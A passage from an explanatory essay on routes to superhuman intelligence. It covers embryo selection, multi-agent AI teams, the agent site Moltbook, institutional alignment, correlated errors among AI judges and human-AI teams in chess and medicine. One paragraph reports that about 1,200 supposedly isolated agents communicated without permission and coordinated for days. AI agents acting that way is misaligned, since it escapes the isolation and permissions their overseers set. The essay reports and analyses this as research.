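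Iterated selection doesn't remove this delay, although ten rounds in the laboratory might take only five years. Cells can't contribute ideas, so the rounds amount to one large step, and the resulting children must grow up before they can contribute any. If caution requires several smaller steps, each needs its own generation of adults. People could still become much more intelligent this way over a few centuries, which would be fast for evolution but too slow to count as an explosion by any other standard.

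### Enhanced people and the risks from AI

Some people who worry about AI want enhanced humans to help. MIRI thought iterated selection might be the only way, apart from copying brains into computers, to amplify human intelligence enough to change the odds of developing safe AI first. Benson-Tilsen hopes a more capable generation could help humanity through rapid change. *Biological superintelligence* goes further, arguing that superhuman minds built like human brains would avoid the problem of giving a machine the right values, if they came before artificial general intelligence. This argument assumes enhanced people would share everyone else's interests, which Vinge could not show even for milder forms of amplification.

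MIRI was unsure whether the effect would be good. Smarter people might be wiser, but they might also build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI thought work on making AI more capable is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe, so having more talented people could help capability work more than safety work.

A child from an embryo implanted today would turn 20 in 2047. *Iterated embryo selection* reports an undated estimate from the forecasting website Metaculus that the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm would happen by 2033. If ten rounds of selection took another five years, the first children would be born around 2038 and would start research careers around 2060. A comment on *Biological superintelligence* also argues that engineered embryos would probably come too late to help. AI might speed up the laboratory work, but the children would still need two decades to grow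 up. Enhanced people could therefore help with the arrival of superhuman AI only if it took several decades, because the technology stalled or governments held it back.

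## Multi-agent AI systems

Unlike an enhanced child, a new copy of a trained AI model can start work within minutes, so developers can build a collective out of software quickly. A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents, often copies of one model, that divide work and exchange messages. Each agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next.

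### How a team of agents works

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare four common designs:

- independent, in which agents work separately and a final step joins their answers together;
- centralised, in which a coordinator hands out tasks and checks what comes back;
- decentralised, in which all the agents exchange messages and debate until they agree;
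- hybrid, which has a coordinator but also lets agents message one another.

One of their examples is financial research on a merger. A centralised team handles it roughly like this:

1. The coordinator splits the question into parts.
2. One agent searches news and regulators' announcements, a second reads the company's official filings, and a third assesses the effect on operations.
3. The three work at the same time, and each sends back its findings.
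4. The coordinator checks the findings against one another and can ask for more work.
5. It merges them into one answer.

A single agent given the same question searched the news, skimmed the filings, and then checked sources one at a time over several more turns. The team covers more material, but its coordinator sees only what the other agents report.

### The argument for a plural intelligence explosion

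Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that superhuman intelligence will come from collectives of agents and people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so the system was more intelligent than he was.
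2. Language models learn from the written record of all this cooperation.
3. When developers reward models only for correct answers, the models begin to argue with themselves.
4. Agents can copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and recombine the results. Each copy can do the same when it meets a hard problem of its own.
5. The next leap will therefore come from billions of people interacting with perhaps trillions of agents.

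They contrast this with the singularity as "a single, titanic mind", citing Vinge's 1993 paper for that view. However, Vinge's paper also listed networks and their users as a possible route to superhuman intelligence.

The history is more mixed than the first step suggests. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, so individual brains improved along with organisation. Evans and his co-authors also say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, but Alex DeCasien and colleagues found in 2017 that diet predicted primates' brain size better than social life did. Evolution also had little room to enlarge the brain, which uses a lot of energy and has to fit through the birth canal. AI companies don't face these limits and can train a bigger model. The third step has the most direct experimental support.

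### Societies of thought

That support comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and four ordinary models. They then used another AI model to look for conversational patterns in the working, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective and setting opposing views against each other.

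The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed these behaviours far more often than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. On the same problems, after adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective. The behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

To test whether the habits help, the team altered a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with words like "Oh!" in conversation, and varied its strength while the model solved number puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

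They also trained a small model on these puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and its reasoning became more conversational as it trained. Models that had first studied dialogues between several characters learned faster than models that had studied monologues, scoring 38 per cent against 28 per cent after 40 steps of training.

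These results are good evidence that a small model does better at arithmetic when it questions its own work. It is less clear that the model needs several characters to do so. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its results about six more times per problem, so the benefit may come from the checking, which happens to use conversational words. Other conversational patterns, picked at random, helped only about 4 points more than non-conversational ones. In the training experiment, attempts to reconcile opposing views hardly increased, and the model without dialogue training eventually caught up.

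Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the models' reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion. Evans and colleagues go further, writing that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. But the causal experiments used small models on simple tasks, and the evidence linking conversational structure to performance on hard problems is statistical.

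### From one model to separate agents

Even if inner dialogue helps, it doesn't follow that separate agents would help too. Within one model, every "voice" can draw on everything the others have written. Separate agents know only what is in their messages. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this as an inequality from information theory:

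*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

*Y* is the correct answer, *C* is the full context available to a single agent, *M* is the message another agent receives instead of *C*, and *I* measures how much information one variable contains about another. Because *M* is a summary of *C*, it can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. A single agent that made perfect use of its context would therefore do at least as well as a team that passed messages.

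Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the founder of the company that built a certain ship was born. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same total budget of thinking tokens, the short pieces of text in which a model writes out its reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent and the best kind of team 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, they were almost equal, at 42.6 and 42.3 per cent. Teams did better only with 100 tokens, which were too few for a single agent or a team to reason properly.

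A chain of agents also did better than one agent when the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the text with random words, probably because working in stages helped to filter out the nonsense. Real agents often work from long and messy records, so this exception could matter in practice.

The inequality applies only when the team starts from the same information as the single agent. In the merger example, the agents search different sources and find facts that a single agent might have missed. Tran and Kiela gave their agents no search tools, so their results are evidence against dividing a chain of reasoning among agents but provide little evidence about dividing a search.

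### Which tasks gain and which lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues gave their agents tools and tested 260 combinations of model, design and task. Teams and single agents had equal computing budgets.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | −35% |
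| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Typed computer commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but results varied hugely between tasks. Financial questions divide naturally into parts, whereas the steps of a Minecraft plan depend on one another. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and put six blocks in place. In a centralised team, only the third agent did anything necessary, after one had researched the recipe and another had checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

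Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this pattern holds, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though people will then give them harder ones. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it could not reliably predict success rates on a new kind of task. The software and command tests also used only 20 problems each.

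The design of a team affects how errors spread. Suppose the agent reading the merger filings mistakes thousands for millions. An independent team puts the wrong figure into its answer, while the coordinator of a centralised team may notice that it clashes with the news reports. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

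Larger teams spend more of their effort on coordination. In the same experiments, the number of turns a team of *n* agents took was roughly

*T* = 2.72 · (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, ten agents would take about 157 turns, compared with about 7 for a single agent, although the researchers tested no more than nine. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Because this result measures only token use, it does not show that eight agents build the best software.

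Giving each design the same amount of computation makes the comparison fair, but people often choose a team of agents in order to use more computation. Anthropic said in June 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and beat a single agent by 90 per cent on an internal test. In one web-browsing test, token use alone explained about 80 per cent of the variation in performance. A team can also finish sooner because its members work in parallel, which brings it closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity. These comparisons all used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better at delegating.

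### Copies and rivals make the same mistakes

Identical agents can duplicate each other's work, like Thompson's copies of a house-painting program, which all paint the same wall. A coordinator can prevent this by giving each copy a different task, but the copies still share the same blind spots. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), two different agents matched or outperformed 16 identical ones, though the models were small.

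Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random errors would coincide a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is natural, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but shared errors make voting among models less reliable whatever their cause.

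AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated judges, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families make judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the nine together were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among 15 models.

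| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (second set) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more likely? | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked. Kohli also counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. The legal test has a clearer standard. For 98.4 per cent of its questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so the group had nearly all the knowledge it needed but, like human groups, had no reliable way to identify which member was right.

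Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong. A system that picks one of its members' answers cannot solve those problems, but a system whose agents build on one another's partial steps might. Evans and his co-authors have this second kind of system in mind, and the voting experiments do not test it.

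Diversity can also lower a team's performance when some members are weaker. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that centralised teams of mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

### Agents at large scale

Evans and colleagues see "embryonic glimpses" of an agent society in Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) puts the site's reported sign-ups at more than 1.5 million by 2 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives a later figure of more than two million. In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days and found that only about 121,000 accounts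 had written posts.

Those agents rarely held conversations. More than 91 per cent of authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and almost two thirds of comments neither supported nor disputed the post above them. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the pattern of contacts was far from random but extreme by human standards. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) says that the site may be a thin imitation of human behaviour, or that agents may have a social life quite unlike ours. Zerhoudi and colleagues' evidence favours imitation. Every half hour, each agent fetched a checklist that included looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting, and the large swings in activity followed changes to the site's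 instructions.

Moltbook is a weak test of what agents could do together, because its agents had no common task and no lasting memory of one another. Agents with a task can behave very differently. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another without permission, and some coordinated for days, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

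Moltbook is far from being a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. Its agents act individually, like the shoppers in the supermarket, although they all have the same goals.

The July case comes closer, because the agents shared information and pursued a common aim. It shows that agents can organise themselves without a human coordinator. But copies of one model with similar tasks will tend to pursue the same aims anyway, so a common aim is not enough to show that the group had a goal of its own. Better evidence would be a settled way of resolving disagreements, or agents dropping their own plans because of a group decision. It would also help to know whether others took over the work when some agents stopped.

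A centralised team meets List and Pettit's conditions more easily because it has a record of its findings, a goal and the means to act. But if one coordinator holds all the beliefs and makes all the decisions, the team may be better described as a single agent with helpers. A decentralised team that votes on separate claims can contradict itself, like the directors voting on the dangerous product.

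### Governing agents through institutions

Developers commonly train models with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Training one model this way shapes every copy of it, so Evans and colleagues, who compare the method to a parent correcting a child, are too quick to conclude that it cannot scale to billions of agents. However, the training does not cover interactions between agents, especially agents that belong to different companies, and Schneider's "megasystem control problem" arises from this gap.

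Evans and colleagues instead propose "institutional alignment". A court works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury are well defined, no matter who fills them, and AI agents could have similar roles with similar limits. Governments would also use AI systems to check other AI systems. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI might review the risk assessments that another branch of government uses. People would keep roles in all these institutions.

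*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends using research on how firms grow to design agent systems. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) discusses institutions for populations of AI research agents and draws on classic work about the norms of science. It also cites AgentCity, a scheme that would divide power among agents much as a constitution does.

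Shared errors are a serious problem for any plan in which AI checks AI. If an AI auditor has the same blind spot as the hiring program it checks, the program will pass the audit. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. In Kohli's study, when nine judges all agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. Checks that work differently are safer, such as a human inspector, a measurement of who was hired or, in mathematics, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

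Moltbook raises doubts about relying on norms to govern agents. Its agents ignored advice to vote for good posts and stay on topic until the site made the advice an explicit step in their checklist. Limits built into the software, however, changed their behaviour at once. This suggests that institutions for agents should rely on such limits. But software rules cover only the cases their designers foresaw, while human courts can use judgement in cases the rules don't fit.

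Human institutions also use punishment and reputation, which work because people have one life and want to protect their future. An AI agent may have no lasting interests, and its owner can replace it with a fresh copy under a new name. Penalties would therefore have to fall on the people or companies that run the agents, who can be hard to trace.

A separation of powers also requires branches that are actually independent. If one company supplied the models for the regulator, the regulated firm and the court, a single flaw in training or a single instruction from the company could affect all three.

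## Teams of people and AI

A human-AI collective is a group whose output combines the judgements or work of people and AI systems. It has one advantage over a team of AI agents, because people and models tend to make different mistakes, whereas models share many of theirs. How much this helps depends on the comparison. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, separate two measures, where *P* is performance:

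augmentation = *P*(person with AI) − *P*(person)

synergy = *P*(person with AI) − the larger of *P*(person) and *P*(AI)

A weak chess player who copies a computer's moves plays far better than they would alone, but no better than the computer. Many studies report only augmentation, the team's improvement over the person alone, which requires no test of the AI alone.

### Human-computer chess teams

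In 1993 Vinge suggested letting human-computer teams play in chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but he doubted anyone had worked much on how a person could use that power to play even better. Kasparov introduced such a format, "advanced chess", in 1998. In eight online "freestyle" tournaments from 2005 to 2008, people could use any help they liked, and chess programs (engines) could also enter alone.

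Two American amateurs won the first freestyle chess tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about the level of ordinary club players. Using three computers and four engines, they beat a computer-assisted team of a grandmaster and a colleague rated above 2600. Kasparov later argued that working well with the machines had mattered more than chess strength. Computing power also mattered. ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) reports that the next winner relied on Hydra, an engine with special-purpose hardware.

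*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that teams had better results than engines alone over the whole series, though engines alone drew many games. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine to evaluate the moves. Freestyle entries made up 85 of the 100 performances that best matched the later engine's choices, but engines alone made slightly smaller errors on average. The teams' advantage was therefore probably real but small.

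Teams still had an advantage over chess engines in 2014. After 18 of the tournament's 29 rounds, teams led engines by 53.5 points to 42.5, equivalent to about 40 rating points, and Nickel's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* reports that a team eventually won. People helped by comparing engines that disagreed, analysing critical lines more deeply and choosing between moves that an engine rated as equal. But they also used up time and made mistakes, and one player missed a win because he trusted engines that rated the position as a draw. Some of the teams' lead may have come from having the white pieces more often, or from running several computers at once.

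By 2017, teams had more or less lost their edge over engines. In the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias tallied the results after 20 rounds of another event, adjusting a few that he thought misleading. Two entries listed as engines had 11.5 points each, and the best teams had 11. Most games were draws.

Wins have since become rare at the top level of correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Edwards (2023) wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that the main hope left for humans might be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are fixed. In the next final, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani,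 2025) states that the other ten were wins only because one player had died, and that the ten players credited with those wins shared the title. The draws show that no player's contribution was enough to beat another person with an engine. They do not prove that the players contributed nothing, since chess may well be a draw with best play.

Chess engines are now far stronger than human players. AI Factory's *The World Computer Chess Championship 2024* rates the top programs at about 3645, against Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882. If the two scales were comparable, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in 100 games against them.

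A person can improve on a chess engine's move only when the engine is wrong and the person notices. As engines improve, those occasions become rare, but the person can still replace a good move with a worse one. Ciancarini and Pareschi think people's useful work then shifts to choosing, tuning and supervising the machines. They cite a 2023 study by Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues, which found that ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once players had strong engines.

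### When two sources of answers beat one

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 questions. The person gets 65 right and the AI gets 80. Both are right on 55, only the AI on 25, only the person on 10, and neither on the last 10. Someone who always knew which to trust would score 90.

A real team has to guess which answer is correct. If it picks the correct answer with probability *q* whenever exactly one of the two is right, it scores 55 + 35*q*. The team beats the AI only if *q* exceeds 25/35, or about 71 per cent. A team that tossed a coin would score 72.5, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

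| | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | AI alone | Team with *q* = 80% | *q* needed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with partly different errors | 55 | 25 | 10 | 80 | 83 | 71% |
| AI that fails only where the person fails | 65 | 15 | 0 | 80 | 77 | 100% |
| Later, better AI | 62 | 30 | 3 | 92 | 88.4 | 91% |

With the later AI, the person knows as much as before and the team is as good at choosing, but including the person now lowers the score by almost four points. Adding a person helps only if the person and the AI make different errors and the team has some way to tell which of them is right.

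Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested the second requirement with simulated chess teams. Each team paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The table shows each side's share of the available points against a third engine when Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

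| Who chose the moves | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team, with a strong engine judging the two moves | 48–50% |
| Team, with a manager trained only on game results | 54% |
| Team, with a manager that simulated the rest of the game | 80% |

The strongest engine used to judge moves would have scored 94 per cent playing its own moves, but it was only a moderately good manager. It apparently evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although weaker players had to do so. The trained manager learned which positions suited which player, without being given the suggested moves.

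When the researchers replaced Leela with much stronger versions, neither the judging engine nor the trained manager could beat Leela playing alone. The manager that simulated the game still could, so some of Maia's moves still helped. But no real team could copy that manager, because it had access to the opponent's program. Human chess players may likewise still have good ideas that nobody can pick out any longer.

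### The evidence up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations on decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing text or making images, though this could be chance because there were only 34 results. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people doing creative work leave the routine parts to the AI, while in most decision experiments the person and the AI each did the whole task.

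Which partner was better mattered even more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

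People made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems studied. People who are good at a task are probably also good at noticing when the AI is wrong, which makes *q* high when the person is the stronger partner and low when the AI is. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. These results are for the AI of several years ago, and AI has since become the stronger partner on many more tasks.

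### Medical diagnosis

The best evidence for synergy since then comes from medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases for which physicians had already supplied 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A program matched different names for the same disease and scored each diagnosis *d* by

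score(*d*) = Σ*ₖ* *wₖ* / *rₖ*

where *rₖ* is the position of *d* on list *k* and *wₖ* is a weight based on the accuracy of that list's source. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a model with a weight of 1.2 lists only the clot. The clot wins, with ½ + 1.2 = 1.7 points against 1.

Adding one physician improved every model's results, even though most models were better than the average physician. Depending on the model, its five suggestions omitted the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases. An individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases, and a group of five physicians in 55 to 65 per cent. The models' wrong answers matched one another more often than they matched the physicians' answers, so combining models with physicians spread the errors over different diagnoses, while support for the correct one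 added up.

The gain was smallest for the best model, and current models are much better than any of these. Physicians probably correct fewer cases now, though nobody can tell how many without repeating the study. The study also used written case summaries that editors had selected partly for their teaching value. Information from real patients is less orderly, but many of their complaints are simpler.

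Physicians who consult a language model can do worse than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked with or without a model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians, so those with access to it mostly failed to benefit from its better answers.

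Later trials found larger gains from combining people and AI. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians and an AI assess cases separately before the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it gave it second, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reported that 77.5 per cent of diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4 per cent without. Both results show that people did better with AI, but not that the pair did better than the AI alone. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a small study of five cases, compared all three. Physicians alone averaged 29.0 points, the AI alone 33.8, and physicians with the AI 33.6.

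One likely reason for the contrast is that Zöller's team combined judgements that people and models had made independently. A physician who has already read the AI's answer no longer gives an independent opinion, and has to know when to overrule it. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, four writers argue that AI alone may soon outperform physician-controlled combinations of the two at five basic mental tasks of medicine. Two of them have commercial interests in care without physicians.

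### Forecasting and work in companies

In forecasting, too, it is better to keep judgements separate before combining them. In a second experiment in their 2024 study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed two language models the median human forecast for each question. This improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28 per cent, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. In November 2025 Rohan Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater reported a similar result with a much stronger system. On questions from busy prediction markets, their AI forecaster was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two beat the price alone, evidently because the AI had information or reasoning that the traders had missed.

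Experiments in companies mostly measure augmentation. In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported on 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble who developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. A second person added almost nothing to average quality once the first had AI, though pairs with AI produced more of the very best ideas. AI also helped technical and commercial staff propose ideas outside their own specialities, which is much of what a colleague from another department would have contributed.

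Harang Ju and Sinan Aral assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an AI partner produced about 60 per cent more per person and wrote better text, but pairs of people made better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, the two groups' work performed about equally well. The AI partner saved labour, but neither this experiment nor the one at Procter & Gamble shows that a team could solve problems that neither member could solve alone.

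### When everyone consults the same model

An AI model can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writer was otherwise less creative, but those stories were also more alike. In 2025 Lennart Meincke and colleagues found the same loss of variety in brainstorming. Nine people who had used ChatGPT to invent a toy using a brick and a fan independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

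This could make a crowd's average estimate less accurate. By the formula for correlated judges, if consulting one model raised the correlation between 100 people's errors from 0.1 to 0.5, their average would be only as accurate as that of two independent judges instead of nine. Each person's typical error would then have to fall by more than half for the crowd to be as accurate as before. It still makes sense for a person who wants one good answer to use the model, but the group's average can become less accurate when everyone does so.

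This loss of variety isn't inevitable. Shota Shiiku and colleagues had 879 people and AI agents repeatedly choose, change and pass on stories in small networks. Networks of only AI agents had the most varied stories at first, but the stories in mixed networks eventually became more varied. Groups can also preserve variety by collecting each member's ideas before anyone consults a model or, less effectively, by giving members different models.

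### Do these teams count as amplified humans?

In Vinge's interface route, the user becomes superhumanly intelligent. On a generous reading, this depends on what the user can do with the AI's help. Two club players using computers beat grandmasters in 2005, and today anyone with a phone can choose better chess moves than the world champion. The user also decides what to work on and what counts as success, so the AI's ability serves a human purpose. Vinge's broad idea of amplification supports this reading.

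The opposing view is that a user whose AI would do as well alone is more like a client than an amplified mind, since hiring a brilliant lawyer does not make someone brilliant at law. On this view only synergy counts, meaning that the team must do better than the AI would alone. Chess teams stopped showing it some time after 2014. The Equational Theories Project is a better example, because people supplied constructions for the last cases that its automated provers had not settled, although stronger AI might now find those constructions without help.

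Synergy seems the better test of whether amplification is a separate route to superhuman intelligence. Without it, the team's superhuman ability comes from the AI, and the user directs that ability. This direction matters a great deal for who controls the result, but it does not make the team more capable than the AI alone.

People can also learn from a machine and then work without it. In a study that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that do not appear in records of human games. They taught some of these ideas to four elite grandmasters, who then did better on test positions. This is a clear case of amplification because the grandmasters' own ability improved, though they remained far weaker than AlphaZero.

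Vinge expected people and AI to be connected much more closely than they are today, when people type questions and read the answers. A faster link might let a person follow more of an AI's reasoning and notice more of its mistakes. The person would still have to decide which of two conflicting judgements to trust. A link that made the person think more like the AI would also remove some of the differences that make the pair useful.

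## How the routes compare, and whether their number matters

A person who works with an AI benefits each time the AI improves, but the person's own abilities change much more slowly. Vinge's routes also progress unevenly, because they build on chips, institutions, brains, household devices or embryos, and what each route builds on limits how fast and how far it can go.

### Five measures

The table compares the routes by how long one round of improvement takes, how much improvement is still possible, how much information the parts can exchange, whether one gain helps produce the next, and who could steer or stop the process. Most entries are rough judgements.

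| Route | One round takes | Headroom | Bandwidth between parts | Do gains feed back? | Who can steer or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Months | More chips, better programs, more copies | Trillions of bits a second between chips | Yes, already | A few companies and their governments |
| Networks with their users | Years, for a new institution or platform | A few billion people | About 13 bits a second by speech | Slowly | Nobody as a whole |
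| Brain interfaces | Years, for a new implant and its trials | One brain | About 5 bits a second for decoded speech | Hardly | Regulators, surgeons and users |
| Digital Gaia | Years, for owners to replace devices | Many devices, little computing | Thousands to millions of bits a second | Mainly through central servers | Manufacturers and network operators |
| Genetic enhancement | 20 to 30 years | Unknown | No new links | Once the children grow up | Parents, clinics and lawmakers |

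In his 2010 notes, Vinge wrote that the human side of the network route is limited to a few billion people however good the links are, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom". About six billion of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people were already online in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, so connecting everyone else would increase the number by little more than a third. At its recent rate of growth, AI computing capacity increases by the same proportion in about three months. Better organisation might still get far more out of the same people, but nobody knows how much more.

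According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom also expected most of the routes to lead eventually to machine superintelligence, though he thought genetic technology might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. His 2014 book gives physical reasons to expect machines to surpass brains. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs through some two billion cycles in that time. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit in a skull. The speed comparison overstates machines' advantage because a brain does an enormous number of slow things at once, but the size advantage remains.

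Bandwidth matters because it limits how well the parts can work as one system. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit per letter. At that rate, someone speaking 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits a second, while an Nvidia H100 chip can exchange about seven trillion bits a second with its neighbours. People make up for some of this gap by sharing much background knowledge. But a developer can copy everything a model has learned onto another machine in minutes, while a professor needs years to pass on part of what she knows.

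One advantage of building on people is that they might keep control. Vinge thought amplification and networks gave some hope that "something like humanity" could guide further progress. He paraphrased the writer David Brin's suggestion that computers could act as an extra layer of brain, while the organic part did what people have always been good at, wanting things and setting goals. That division of labour is attractive for one person with one machine, but it helps less with a network of billions of users who want different things and have no common way to decide.

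### Implants and the brain's own limits

*SRG 4* summarises why Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence:

- Implants carry substantial health risks.
- Eyes, ears and hands already move information in and out of the brain, and are hard to compete with.
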